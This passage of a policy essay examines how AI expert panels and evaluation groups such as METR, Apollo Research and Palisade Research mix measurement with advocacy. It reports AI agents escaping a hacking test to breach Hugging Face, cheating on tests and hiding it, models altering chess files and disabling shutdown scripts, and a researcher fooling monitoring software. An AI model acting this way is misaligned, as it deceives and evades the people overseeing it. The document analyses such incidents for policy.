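Research priorities are still recommendations, and a government that funds one subject has less money for another. It also proved hard to keep research separate from policy. In the chapter on child safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that the science is comparatively mature and that the main problem is getting companies to adopt common standards, which more research won't solve. The executive summary goes further and says that better methods are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". It doesn't say whether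 those incentives should come from fines, insurance or something else, so the contributors could agree that incentives are needed without settling the question that divides them.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before its release is a good subject for comparing these documents, because nearly all of them discuss it.

| Document | What it says about testing before release | What it asks for |
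|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | "Reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" | Nothing |
| UN panel's preliminary report (United Nations) | Without independent assessment, safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" | Nothing directly |
| Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) | Tests should cover the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm | Research on such tests |
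| "Managing extreme AI risks", 2024 | Outside auditors need deep access from the start of a model's development | A legal duty on developers to grant it |

The sentence from the *International AI Safety Report* is the most neutral. The report's reason is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A supporter of regulation could conclude that governments should pay for better tests and make them compulsory. An opponent could conclude that it is too early to write unreliable tests into law, and a campaigner for a pause could argue that nobody should release models that can't be tested properly. All three conclusions require a further judgement about how to act when tests are unreliable, which the sentence doesn't provide.

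The UN panel's sentence is less neutral. It compares AI with medicines and aircraft, for which the law requires independent checks, and the word "goodwill" makes the present arrangement sound flimsy. Few readers could finish the passage thinking that developers should go on testing their own models. The panel also writes that companies largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share, and these plainer statements of fact would have been enough.

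At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio answered that this wasn't the panel's role. A few minutes later, another reporter asked what pressure would make governments act, and Ressa listed independent assessment, national safety institutes and incident reporting. All three appear in the panel's report, but as an answer to that question they sounded like policy recommendations.

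The panel comes closest to a recommendation in its chapter on governance. It writes that developers, governments and scientists need "more sustained processes" for discussing AI, and that a platform at the UN is "one promising option". This may well be true, but a UN panel has an institutional interest in a UN platform, and the chapter names several other venues without examining in the same detail how they could be improved.

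### Facts or options

The two co-chairs describe the UN panel's job differently. Bengio talked at the launch about "laying out the facts that scientists can observe", which is the work of a science arbiter. Ressa said "we give the evidence and the options", which is closer to honest brokering.

Most of the UN report fits Bengio's description, but one table fits Ressa's. It compares four ways of releasing a model, from keeping everything proprietary to developing it entirely in the open. For each, the panel estimates how much control outsiders get and how well the developer can prevent misuse. Proprietary models give outsiders no control, and their developers can prevent misuse best, though still not well enough. Open models give outsiders much more control but leave the developer almost no way to stop misuse. The panel doesn't say which option is best, so a government that fears dependence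 on foreign companies and one that fears cyberattacks can use the same table and choose differently.

The *International AI Safety Report* also has chapters on risk management, which describe capability tests, incident reporting, technical safeguards and ways to make society more resilient, along with the limits of these measures. These are mostly things that developers do or that would help under any law. A minister choosing between licensing and a reporting duty will find relevant facts in it, but neither report's executive summary compares the two policies.

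A broker's page on testing might start with four options. The government could leave testing to developers, make them publish their results, require outside tests before release, or let a regulator block the release of a model that fails. The broker would estimate how long each option delays a product and how many dangerous models it would catch, and would explain what each requires of the state. The last two, for instance, would achieve little without testers who understand the models, and the UN panel notes that most governments lack such people.

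The panel probably couldn't fill in such a page with any confidence. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. A broker can list the options, but the list is much less useful if nobody knows what they would achieve. For now, the experts may be acting as arbiters partly because they know more about AI models than about AI policies. Studies of how existing rules perform would make brokering easier, and the panel plans a brief on that subject.

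### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio is open about having two roles. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a Transformer interview given just before the launch of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, he spoke as a researcher and not as the report's chair. He said it was "in the rational interest of various countries" to reach an international agreement on AI, as they had done on nuclear risks. At the UN briefing, Ressa also said she was not speaking as chair before suggesting that citizens should take up the issue if governments failed to act.

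The arrangement has advantages. A rule against Bengio voicing his opinions about treaties would leave the public debate less informed. By announcing the switch, he tells listeners which of his statements a large group of experts has checked and which are his own. The alternative, a chair with no opinion on AI policy, might well know too little about AI to do the job.

Pielke thinks brokering and arbitration suit committees better than individuals, and the 2026 report offers some support for this. Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, and that the early evidence shows no effect on overall employment. A campaigner working alone would have been tempted to play down both findings.

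How well a committee protects against bias depends on its rules. The UN panel's 40 members have to agree broadly on the text. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility and the writers may reject any comment. A chair can influence such a report by choosing what to emphasise, even if every sentence is accurate. Nothing in the 2026 edition proves that Bengio has done this, but a sceptic can't rule it out by reading the text.

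The more practical objection is that audiences often don't notice when someone switches between speaking for a panel and speaking for themselves. Before he spoke as a researcher in the *Transformer* interview, Bengio had said that slow progress on managing risks leaves the next step to policymakers, and that remark became the headline. ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, identified him as the panel's co-chair when it quoted him saying that "we need a coordinated international and democratic approach" to AI. ITU's readers had no way of knowing whether this mild recommendation came from the panel or from Bengio.

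Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) quotes a joint message from the panel's co-chairs, released with the UN report, that AI is becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The report's executive summary expresses a related worry more carefully, stating that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture". The co-chairs' message doesn't recommend a policy, but it uses the panel's authority to support a much stronger version of wording that they had negotiated with the panel's 38 other members.

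Guterres added to the confusion at the same launch by telling governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). As a politician, he is free to advocate any policy. Out of respect for the panel's independence, he left the room before the co-chairs spoke, but viewers of the evening news may not have noticed that either.

Bengio has another interest because he co-leads LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build AI focused on honest answers. When a journalist asked at the briefing what AI would do to the media, he said that developers could build AI of this kind, though it might not be the most profitable kind. He didn't mention LawZero in that answer, although the *International AI Safety Report* lists the affiliation next to his name. Even if the idea is excellent, a listener would want to know that he has his own project in the field.

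Separating the roles of honest broker and issue advocate works well in written reports, which carry disclaimers and are checked by other experts. It works much less well in speech, especially at a launch, when reporters want to know what should happen next and the speaker has strong opinions. The IPCC had the same difficulty with its chairman, Pachauri. Bengio handles it more openly than most, but an official who dislikes the findings can still point to his campaigning as a reason to ignore them. Experiments are needed to measure how much such campaigning reduces an expert's credibility.

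### What neutrality bought

If neutrality makes a report acceptable to more governments, neutral reports should have broad support. The governments behind the *International AI Safety Report* include China and close allies of the United States. They probably would not all nominate experts to a group that would tell them whether to license AI developers. The UN panel has even wider support, with 117 countries voting to appoint its members and only two voting against. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

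Nominating an adviser or voting for a list of names does not mean that a government accepts the findings. The UN vote also took place in February 2026, almost five months before the panel published anything, so the countries approved only its non-prescriptive mandate. Nobody has tested whether governments respond differently to the same report with and without recommendations.

The important exception is the United States, which backed the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the 2026 edition. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then chosen not to sign the final version. They gave no public reason. The country had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the decision may have had more to do with international bodies in general than with the report itself.

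The American objection to the UN panel fits this explanation. According to the UN record of the vote, the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel has no power to regulate and isn't allowed to recommend regulation. The United States and Paraguay voted against the panel, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

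The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The country that could do most with the findings therefore still objects to the panel, despite its neutrality. Ressa is right that the report is usable in Washington, since American officials can read it whether or not their government voted for the panel. But careful wording won't satisfy a government that objects to the institution. Neutrality may have mattered more in the countries that did join. Several of them would probably have seen a list of recommendations as an attempt by AI's leading powers or leading critics to write their laws for them.

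### A consensus without governments

Bommasani has proposed a way to form scientific consensus that wouldn't depend on governments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he argues that researchers already have ways to produce evidence and are developing ways to summarise it, but have no mechanism for agreeing on what it means for policy. He wants NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences, to provide that mechanism, starting with small trials that draw on the IPCC's experience.

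He anticipates two objections, that AI researchers disagree too much and that the conference should stay out of policy. The first is more serious. The forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 barely converged, and a conference is unlikely to do better on the same question. It might do well on narrower questions, such as how reliably auditors can detect a model that behaves differently during tests, because most of the people who know the answers attend NeurIPS.

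The conference would be a weaker judge of policies. Its members know how models work, but a choice between audits and licensing also depends on law, economics and how regulators behave. Many of its leading researchers also work for the companies that would have to obey the rules. NeurIPS would be doing useful science arbitration if it voted that outside audits can detect concealed mistakes, but it would become an issue advocate if it voted that governments should require those audits, and members who opposed the policy could fairly object to their professional meeting campaigning for it.

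One advantage of a conference over the UN panel is that no government appoints its members. The United States could not object that NeurIPS had exceeded its mandate, and a Chinese or Indian researcher could take part without a nomination. But Bommasani would give up the panel's access to governments, which have agreed to attend a meeting where it can present its findings. They could leave a NeurIPS statement unread, like any other document from scientists.

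## Evaluation organisations that measure AI systems and propose rules

Expert panels depend partly on the work of evaluation organisations, some of which also recommend policies to governments. The heads of two such organisations, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, testified on 30 September at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's hearing *Rogue AI* (2026), which was about attacks by AI agents. (An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps.) Both men described what researchers had observed and recommended changes.

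### How a proposal can affect a measurement

Suppose that Ruth, the invented researcher who studies hidden mistakes, now runs an evaluation organisation that publicly supports a licensing bill. She has money for one more study. She could test whether models hide more mistakes when the work gets harder, or whether a cheap program that scans activity logs would catch nearly all of them. If the program worked well, the case for licensing would be weaker. If Ruth chooses the first study, everything she publishes may be accurate, but parliament won't see a result that might have helped the bill's opponents.

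Her support for the bill could also affect how she classifies borderline cases, because a higher count of hidden mistakes would help the bill.

Developers may also react to the proposal. A company that opposes licensing can refuse to let Ruth test its next model before release, and she would then know less about the newest systems than a colleague who had made no proposal. If she expects this, she might soften the proposal, or soften a finding that embarrasses the company. An organisation with no policy positions would still be tempted to soften such findings if it needed the developers' permission to do its work.

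When evaluators stay out of policy altogether, lawmakers lose the advice of some of the people who know the tests best. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework for frontier AI whose provisions on evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability all depended on the term "severe risk", which it did not define. Several of the dangers it covered, including loss of control, have no agreed evaluation method. The drafters would have left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. Someone who runs such tests could have told the drafters which of these dangers can be measured today. The companies could have told them too, and concern for neutrality probably wouldn't stop them from advising lawmakers.

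### What METR measures

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR aims to develop scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks from AI and to help companies, policymakers and the public make better decisions. This aim includes policy but doesn't favour a particular policy.

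METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers give models software tasks and record how long skilled people need for the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. An imaginary model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a *k* of 1 would complete half of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute ones. Someone who wants to alarm a legislator can quote the hour, and someone who wants to reassure her can quote the 15 minutes. METR publishes figures for both success rates.

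In its original study, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost no guide to whether AI will transform the economy or endanger anyone. A computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few punish mistakes. He also complains that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. He gives METR credit for being open about the limits of the tasks, but less credit for openness about the sample.

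"Almost nothing" seems too strong, since a steady rise on one kind of task is informative about that kind of task. But Witkin is right that people read far more into the graph. METR (2025) similarly admitted in its notes on scientific communication that many readers had taken the trend to cover all tasks. METR was only comfortable making claims about software tasks that a computer can score, and its staff wished they had made this clearer in the blog post.

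METR also judges how dangerous the overall situation is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expects sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Campaigners for a pause and AI companies could both cite parts of this assessment to support their positions.

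### METR's terms with developers

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other companies have given it access to models and credits for using them. It has also tested a few models, such as DeepSeek's, without their developers' involvement. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

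Under this arrangement, a company can't delete METR's conclusions, such as the statement that the company's agents might go rogue, but it can withhold the internal evidence that would convince a sceptic. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and an outside expert who thinks METR overstated or understated the risk has less evidence to make that case.

METR's confidentiality rules have a similar drawback. METR said in February 2026 that its staff may comment on a developer using only public information. They can say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid sweeping comparisons between companies except in official statements. The rules are sensible, and without them METR would probably see very little. But a senator who asks METR's president which company worries him most may not hear everything the president knows.

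Access also depends on companies' goodwill. The legal experts Arnold and Llerena write in Common Dreams that, as far as they know, the only people to examine OpenAI's most serious incident did so at the company's discretion. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and call in outside experts such as METR. This power would ease the conflict between measuring AI systems and proposing rules, because a company could no longer punish an evaluator for its opinions by denying it access.

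### METR's policy work

METR's list of its posts includes five comments on government plans between June 2023 and March 2025. One was about a proposed rule that would require developers to report on advanced models and computing clusters. METR has also advised the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of this work may not be public, since METR's confidentiality levels cover policy work as well as models.

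METR's March 2025 comment responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI action plan. METR suggested that the government "prepare and consider" several interventions "as future circumstances may warrant". These would require companies to report training runs and deployments above some scale, have outsiders oversee plans for public safety and national security, and tighten information security for models above some level of capability. This is cautious advocacy, because METR named the policies it thought the government might need but left open whether to use them and at what thresholds.

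METR has been less tentative about what companies should do. In September 2023, shortly before it separated from the Alignment Research Center, the group published a case for responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger precautions as its models become more capable. It then advised developers on such policies, and it now reviews the reports some of them publish on their own risks. Accountants worry about combining advice and review, because an auditor who helped design a client's system may be slow to find fault with it. The worry is fairly mild in METR's case, because its reviewers can criticise how a company applied a policy without admitting that the idea was bad. But they are not the best people to judge whether voluntary policies were a good idea.

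Since the summer of 2026, METR has also asked for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review them, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It is therefore in a good position to know what investigators need, and it is also one of the few organisations that could carry out such investigations.

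### The Senate testimony

The hearing's main example was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to break into computer systems, and hundreds of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated, but TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* notes limits to what they could establish, including about earlier training incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

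Painter (2026) opens *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* as a science arbiter would, by saying that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". The table sorts his main statements at the hearing, as reported by Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

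| What Painter told the senators | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Of about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack | Finding |
| The agents cheated on their tests and spent days trying to conceal it | Finding |
| The attack was an offshoot of a more ambitious goal | Finding that relies on interpreting the agents' behaviour |
| Agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor them | Finding, given as a warning |
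| The government and companies should tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents | Recommendation |

Neither journalist reports that Painter gave the senators alternatives to compare. An honest broker might have explained that Congress could leave disclosure to the companies, require confidential reports to an agency, require public reports, or set up the investigating body that Arnold and Llerena want. Public reports would let other developers learn from an accident, but they might also show attackers what works. In these accounts, Painter asked for more disclosure without insisting on a law, which leaves most of these options open.

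Painter's recommendation also stays close to his evidence. METR learned what the agents had done because OpenAI let it look, so he knows from experience what the public would otherwise have missed. To accept his advice, a senator has to assume only that wider knowledge of such incidents does more good than harm. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, kept returning to whether developers should pay for the damage their agents cause. Neither report shows Painter taking a side on that question, which he could not have answered from METR's tests.

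Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, testified at the same hearing as an open advocate. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He told the senators that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that he wanted Congress to make developers disclose incident logs and how they divide their computing power, and that he raised the possibility of requiring them to spend less on making models more capable. The committee was probably better informed for hearing both Kokotajlo and Painter, who said less about policy but had kept the inside access that Kokotajlo gave up.

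Listeners might still have wanted to know more about Painter's position. *The White House's Secret AI Rules* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists him as an adjunct senior fellow there. The fellowship is another sign that METR's president takes part in policy debates as well as providing measurements, though it doesn't make his findings less reliable.

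### A trial that found AI slowed people down

An evaluation organisation whose worries influenced its publications would probably hold back or play down results that make AI look less powerful. METR had such a result in 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and models from Anthropic's Claude family.

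The Decoder reports that the programmers had predicted AI would make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but even after the experiment they thought it had sped them up. One participant, writing on domenic.me, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40% longer, which only just excludes no effect.

The slowdown was awkward for METR because many of its researchers believe that AI systems are improving quickly and that humanity is unprepared for them. METR had also recently published the time-horizon graph, which seemed to show this fast improvement. It ran the trial partly to estimate how much AI might speed up AI research, which is one of the main reasons for expecting sudden progress. The result suggested that this effect was smaller than many people thought, at least for these programmers and tools.

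METR's staff had a defensible reason to play down their finding that AI slowed programmers down. They thought their other finding, that people overestimate how much AI helps them, had stronger statistical support and would probably hold in more settings. They considered making it the heading of the main graph, but decided against this because they had measured a real slowdown. They also recognised that they might be wrong about AI's abilities, in which case giving the more comfortable finding prominence over the slowdown would mislead people. They added details about the programmers and projects to the graph's title and subtitle so that readers wouldn't generalise too far. METR's summary, quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

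The episode is good evidence of METR's honesty, and the published reasoning strengthens that evidence, since most organisations don't explain which headings they rejected. But it is only one case, and publishing the finding may have involved little sacrifice for METR, because surprising findings attract attention whatever they show. A stronger test would be a record of every study METR started, including any it abandoned.

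A later METR survey suggests that AI does help. It covered 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median worker reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Its own 2025 trial provides one, because the programmers in it also believed that AI was helping them when it wasn't. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, since it covers newer tools and different people, but self-reports can't replace measurements. METR published the survey with that warning, which is consistent with how it handled the slowdown.

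### Institutes inside government

Government institutes relate to policy differently because they work for the governments that make it. When Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator and would not determine regulation. The institute's most visible contribution to policy is running the secretariat of the policy-neutral *International AI Safety Report*. In public, it is therefore close to a pure science arbiter, though its officials can also give ministers their opinions in private.

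CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The department described it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing AI, and also gave it the job of defending American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. That second task commits CAISI to a policy position. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well be right, but the department responsible for them wants American AI to outcompete foreign AI.

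Neither government institute depends on a philanthropist's approval or sells audits, and a government can show its own testers secrets that it would not give to a charity. But ministers can change an institute's name and purpose after an election, while METR can publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

### Apollo, Epoch and AVERI

Apollo Research studies what it calls scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal. Its chief executive, Hobbhahn, was much more specific than Painter about what Congress should do. LaCasse reports that he asked lawmakers to consider requiring "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers test a model throughout its development with the same access as an employee. He also wanted companies to monitor their agents and keep models' written reasoning readable by humans. Liu reports that he called the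 recent incidents "warning shots" and said that next time "we may not be so lucky". He was openly an issue advocate, and a law requiring embedded evaluations would create demand for organisations like his.

Epoch AI describes itself as a research institute studying the trajectory of AI. It publishes data, benchmarks and forecasts, usually without telling governments what to do about them. With METR, it built MirrorCode, a test in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR reports that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Of these organisations, Epoch is the closest to Pielke's pure scientist. Its restraint allows companies, regulators and campaigners to cite the same chart, but also leaves Epoch with little control over what they claim the chart proves.

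Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI develops standards for audits and argues for them, but doesn't carry them out. Its position is easier to assess than that of an organisation that both recommends evaluation and does it, because AVERI states its policy goal openly and has no audit business of its own.

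### Rules that create work for evaluators

Several laws and promises in 2026 would give evaluators more to do.

| Measure | What it involves | What evaluators could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits of developers | Work that comes back every year |
| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | An official credential |
| The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress | Audits and assessments, with federal licences for independent assessors | Work for organisations that obtain a licence |
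| The White House accord of September 2026 | An external auditor | Work for as long as the companies keep their promise |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators embedded in the companies | Access that outsiders have rarely had |

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that it would let a new under secretary of commerce license organisations to assess companies' practices, and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An article in Fortune (2026) predicts that the act would make independent verification its own field, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, and mentions METR among those who already have the skills. The accord is much weaker because, as Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out at the hearing, companies that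 are only "morally bound" could stop being bound.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become the approved evaluator, with existing safety groups, startups and contractors such as Booz Allen among the possible candidates. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article on the conservative site Blaze Media, reports that Anthropic had arranged for METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations' systems.

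METR doesn't charge for risk assessments, so its interest in compulsory evaluation is not an ordinary commercial one, but it could still gain staff, influence and access. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* overlooks this when it describes the three invited researchers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written. One of them was METR's Ajeya Cotra. Her stake is much smaller than that of the head of OpenAI, but a rule requiring every developer to hire outside evaluators would matter a great deal to her employer.

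Critics also object that evaluators are too close to the people they evaluate. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee has moved to METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. The timing matters, but the wider problem remains that few people understand frontier models and many of them know one another. Blaze Media also points to METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. The article lists friendships, marriages and former employers, but no finding that METR got wrong because of them.

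### Doctors also recommend medicine

An evaluator who recommends testing can reply that people don't usually think a cardiologist is corrupt for telling a patient to see a cardiologist. People who test AI models for a living naturally think that testing has some use.

The other testimony at the Senate hearing partly supports this reply. Paul Ohm, a law professor, recommended new laws. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, wanted better sharing of information about cyberattacks. Kokotajlo, a forecaster, asked for information that would help people predict AI progress. Experts seem to recommend more of whatever they know about, even when they have little money at stake. This makes the accusation of greed less plausible, but it also means a committee made up only of evaluators would probably overrate evaluation.

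A calculation shows how much a listener should discount such advice. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that compulsory audits would prevent serious accidents. A disinterested adviser would recommend audits 80% of the time if they work and 20% of the time if they don't. An adviser who carries out audits would recommend them 95% and 80% of the time, respectively. A recommendation from the disinterested adviser should raise the senator's estimate to 80%, but one from the adviser who carries out audits should raise it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

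| Adviser | Chance that audits work if the adviser recommends them | Chance if the adviser advises against them |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% |
| Carries out audits | 54% | 20% |

The auditor's recommendation of compulsory audits barely changes the senator's mind, because the auditor would probably have recommended them whether or not they were needed. But if the auditor advises against compulsory audits, the senator should take that as seriously as the same advice from someone with no stake.

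Cotra has come fairly close to giving such advice. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in her own name, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. She still thinks verification is a valuable role for outside groups to aim for, so she isn't arguing against her employer's line of work. But someone who only wanted to sell audits would be unlikely to tell customers that auditing isn't ready.

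METR has also argued that testing a model just before its public release does not adequately manage risk. This is weaker evidence of disinterest, because the obvious remedy is to test earlier and more often, which would give METR more work. Its shortage of staff is stronger evidence. Business Standard reports that Barnes has struggled to hire enough researchers, even though METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. An organisation that can't fill its posts has less reason to invent demand for its services, although a legal requirement could still make it larger and more powerful.

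Before doctors prescribe a new drug, other people have usually tested it on patients and a regulator has checked the results. Nobody has comparable evidence that annual audits prevent AI accidents, so the comparison with medicine fails. In many countries, doctors also don't sell the pills they prescribe, whereas some of the people recommending audits would carry them out.

Researchers could start collecting that evidence without waiting for a law. METR has already done something like a test of one safeguard. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read current models' reasoning. Developers could test auditors in the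 same way, by planting 20 known faults in a model and its records and counting how many an audit team finds. If the team found 18, a senator would have a good reason to require audits and wouldn't have to rely on trusting the auditors. If it found three, annual audits could do harm by reassuring people about models that nobody had properly checked.

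## Organisations that produce evidence in order to persuade

METR hopes to influence policy, but it mostly publishes measurements that either side of a debate can use. Some other organisations say openly that they do research to persuade policymakers and the public to take the dangers of AI seriously, so they aren't stealth advocates. They aren't necessarily issue advocates either, because convincing a senator that AI is dangerous doesn't commit anyone to a policy. In practice, though, most of them also recommend policies.

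### Question, conduct and presentation

A study can be partisan in its question, in how the researchers carry it out, or in how they present the result. Suppose Ruth, the invented researcher who studies hidden mistakes, starts a group to warn the public about them.

| Part of the study | What a partisan might do | Where an outsider could look |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Test whether models hide mistakes, but never whether they admit them unprompted | The group's list of publications |
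| Conduct | Count every borderline case as concealment | The activity logs and the grading |
| Presentation | Announce that "AI lies to its bosses" when a model hid 24 mistakes in 200 tasks | The paper behind the headline |

Choosing a research question for partisan reasons is fairly harmless, and every cancer charity does it. Conducting the research in a partisan way is much worse because it can make the result false. Presenting the result in a partisan way leaves it true but gives the audience a false belief. People who accuse a group of "motivated research" often mean one of these but offer evidence of another.

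### Palisade Research

Palisade Research is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, helped build Anthropic's information security programme. Palisade says its mission is to help people and institutions "build the understanding needed to avoid permanent disempowerment ...". Palisade's head of research put it more bluntly in a talk, *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025): "We build demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public."

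Two demonstrations from 2025 made Palisade well known. In one, Palisade told AI models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and some altered the game files instead of outplaying it. In the other, some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, disabled a script that was about to switch them off. A few did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

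In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade Research reported that it had briefed dozens of policymakers over the previous year, including members of Congress, and that it now had one staff member working full-time in Washington. It also shows officials other groups' findings, such as METR's time horizons. When policymakers suddenly need to understand something new, Palisade wants to be "the people they call", which is the role of a science arbiter. But it also planned to help them draft policy proposals, which is closer to advocacy.

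Palisade puts a lot of work into its explanations. A staff member described about 65 sessions in 2025 in which they explained AI to small groups of paid volunteers, many of them students, and noted what confused or surprised them. Only about three sessions followed the participants' own curiosity. The aim was to make videos correcting common misunderstandings. Palisade also found that a language model solving a cipher impressed people far more than one solving a graduate-level maths problem, because they could follow the reasoning and had just tried the cipher themselves. These methods are useful for both good teaching and political campaigning.

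Palisade's clearest policy advocacy came in 2024. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft rule under which developers of the most powerful models, and the cloud companies that supply computing power, would report to the US Commerce Department. Palisade Research asked the department to strengthen the rule in five ways:

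- a protected or anonymous channel for employees' concerns
- quarterly government interviews with employees
- companies' forecasts of when models will gain dangerous abilities
- a summary form that non-experts can understand
- notice within five days of any major advance with imminent implications for national defence

All five would give the government more information, and none would stop a company from building anything. Palisade was a moderate issue advocate here.

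### The dispute over motivated research

Readers argued about Palisade's methods in the forum comments under its appeal. One critic wrote that you could roughly guess Palisade's results from its overall views, and asked whether that made its work motivated research. Another suspected that Palisade kept changing an experiment until it looked scary and then published it.

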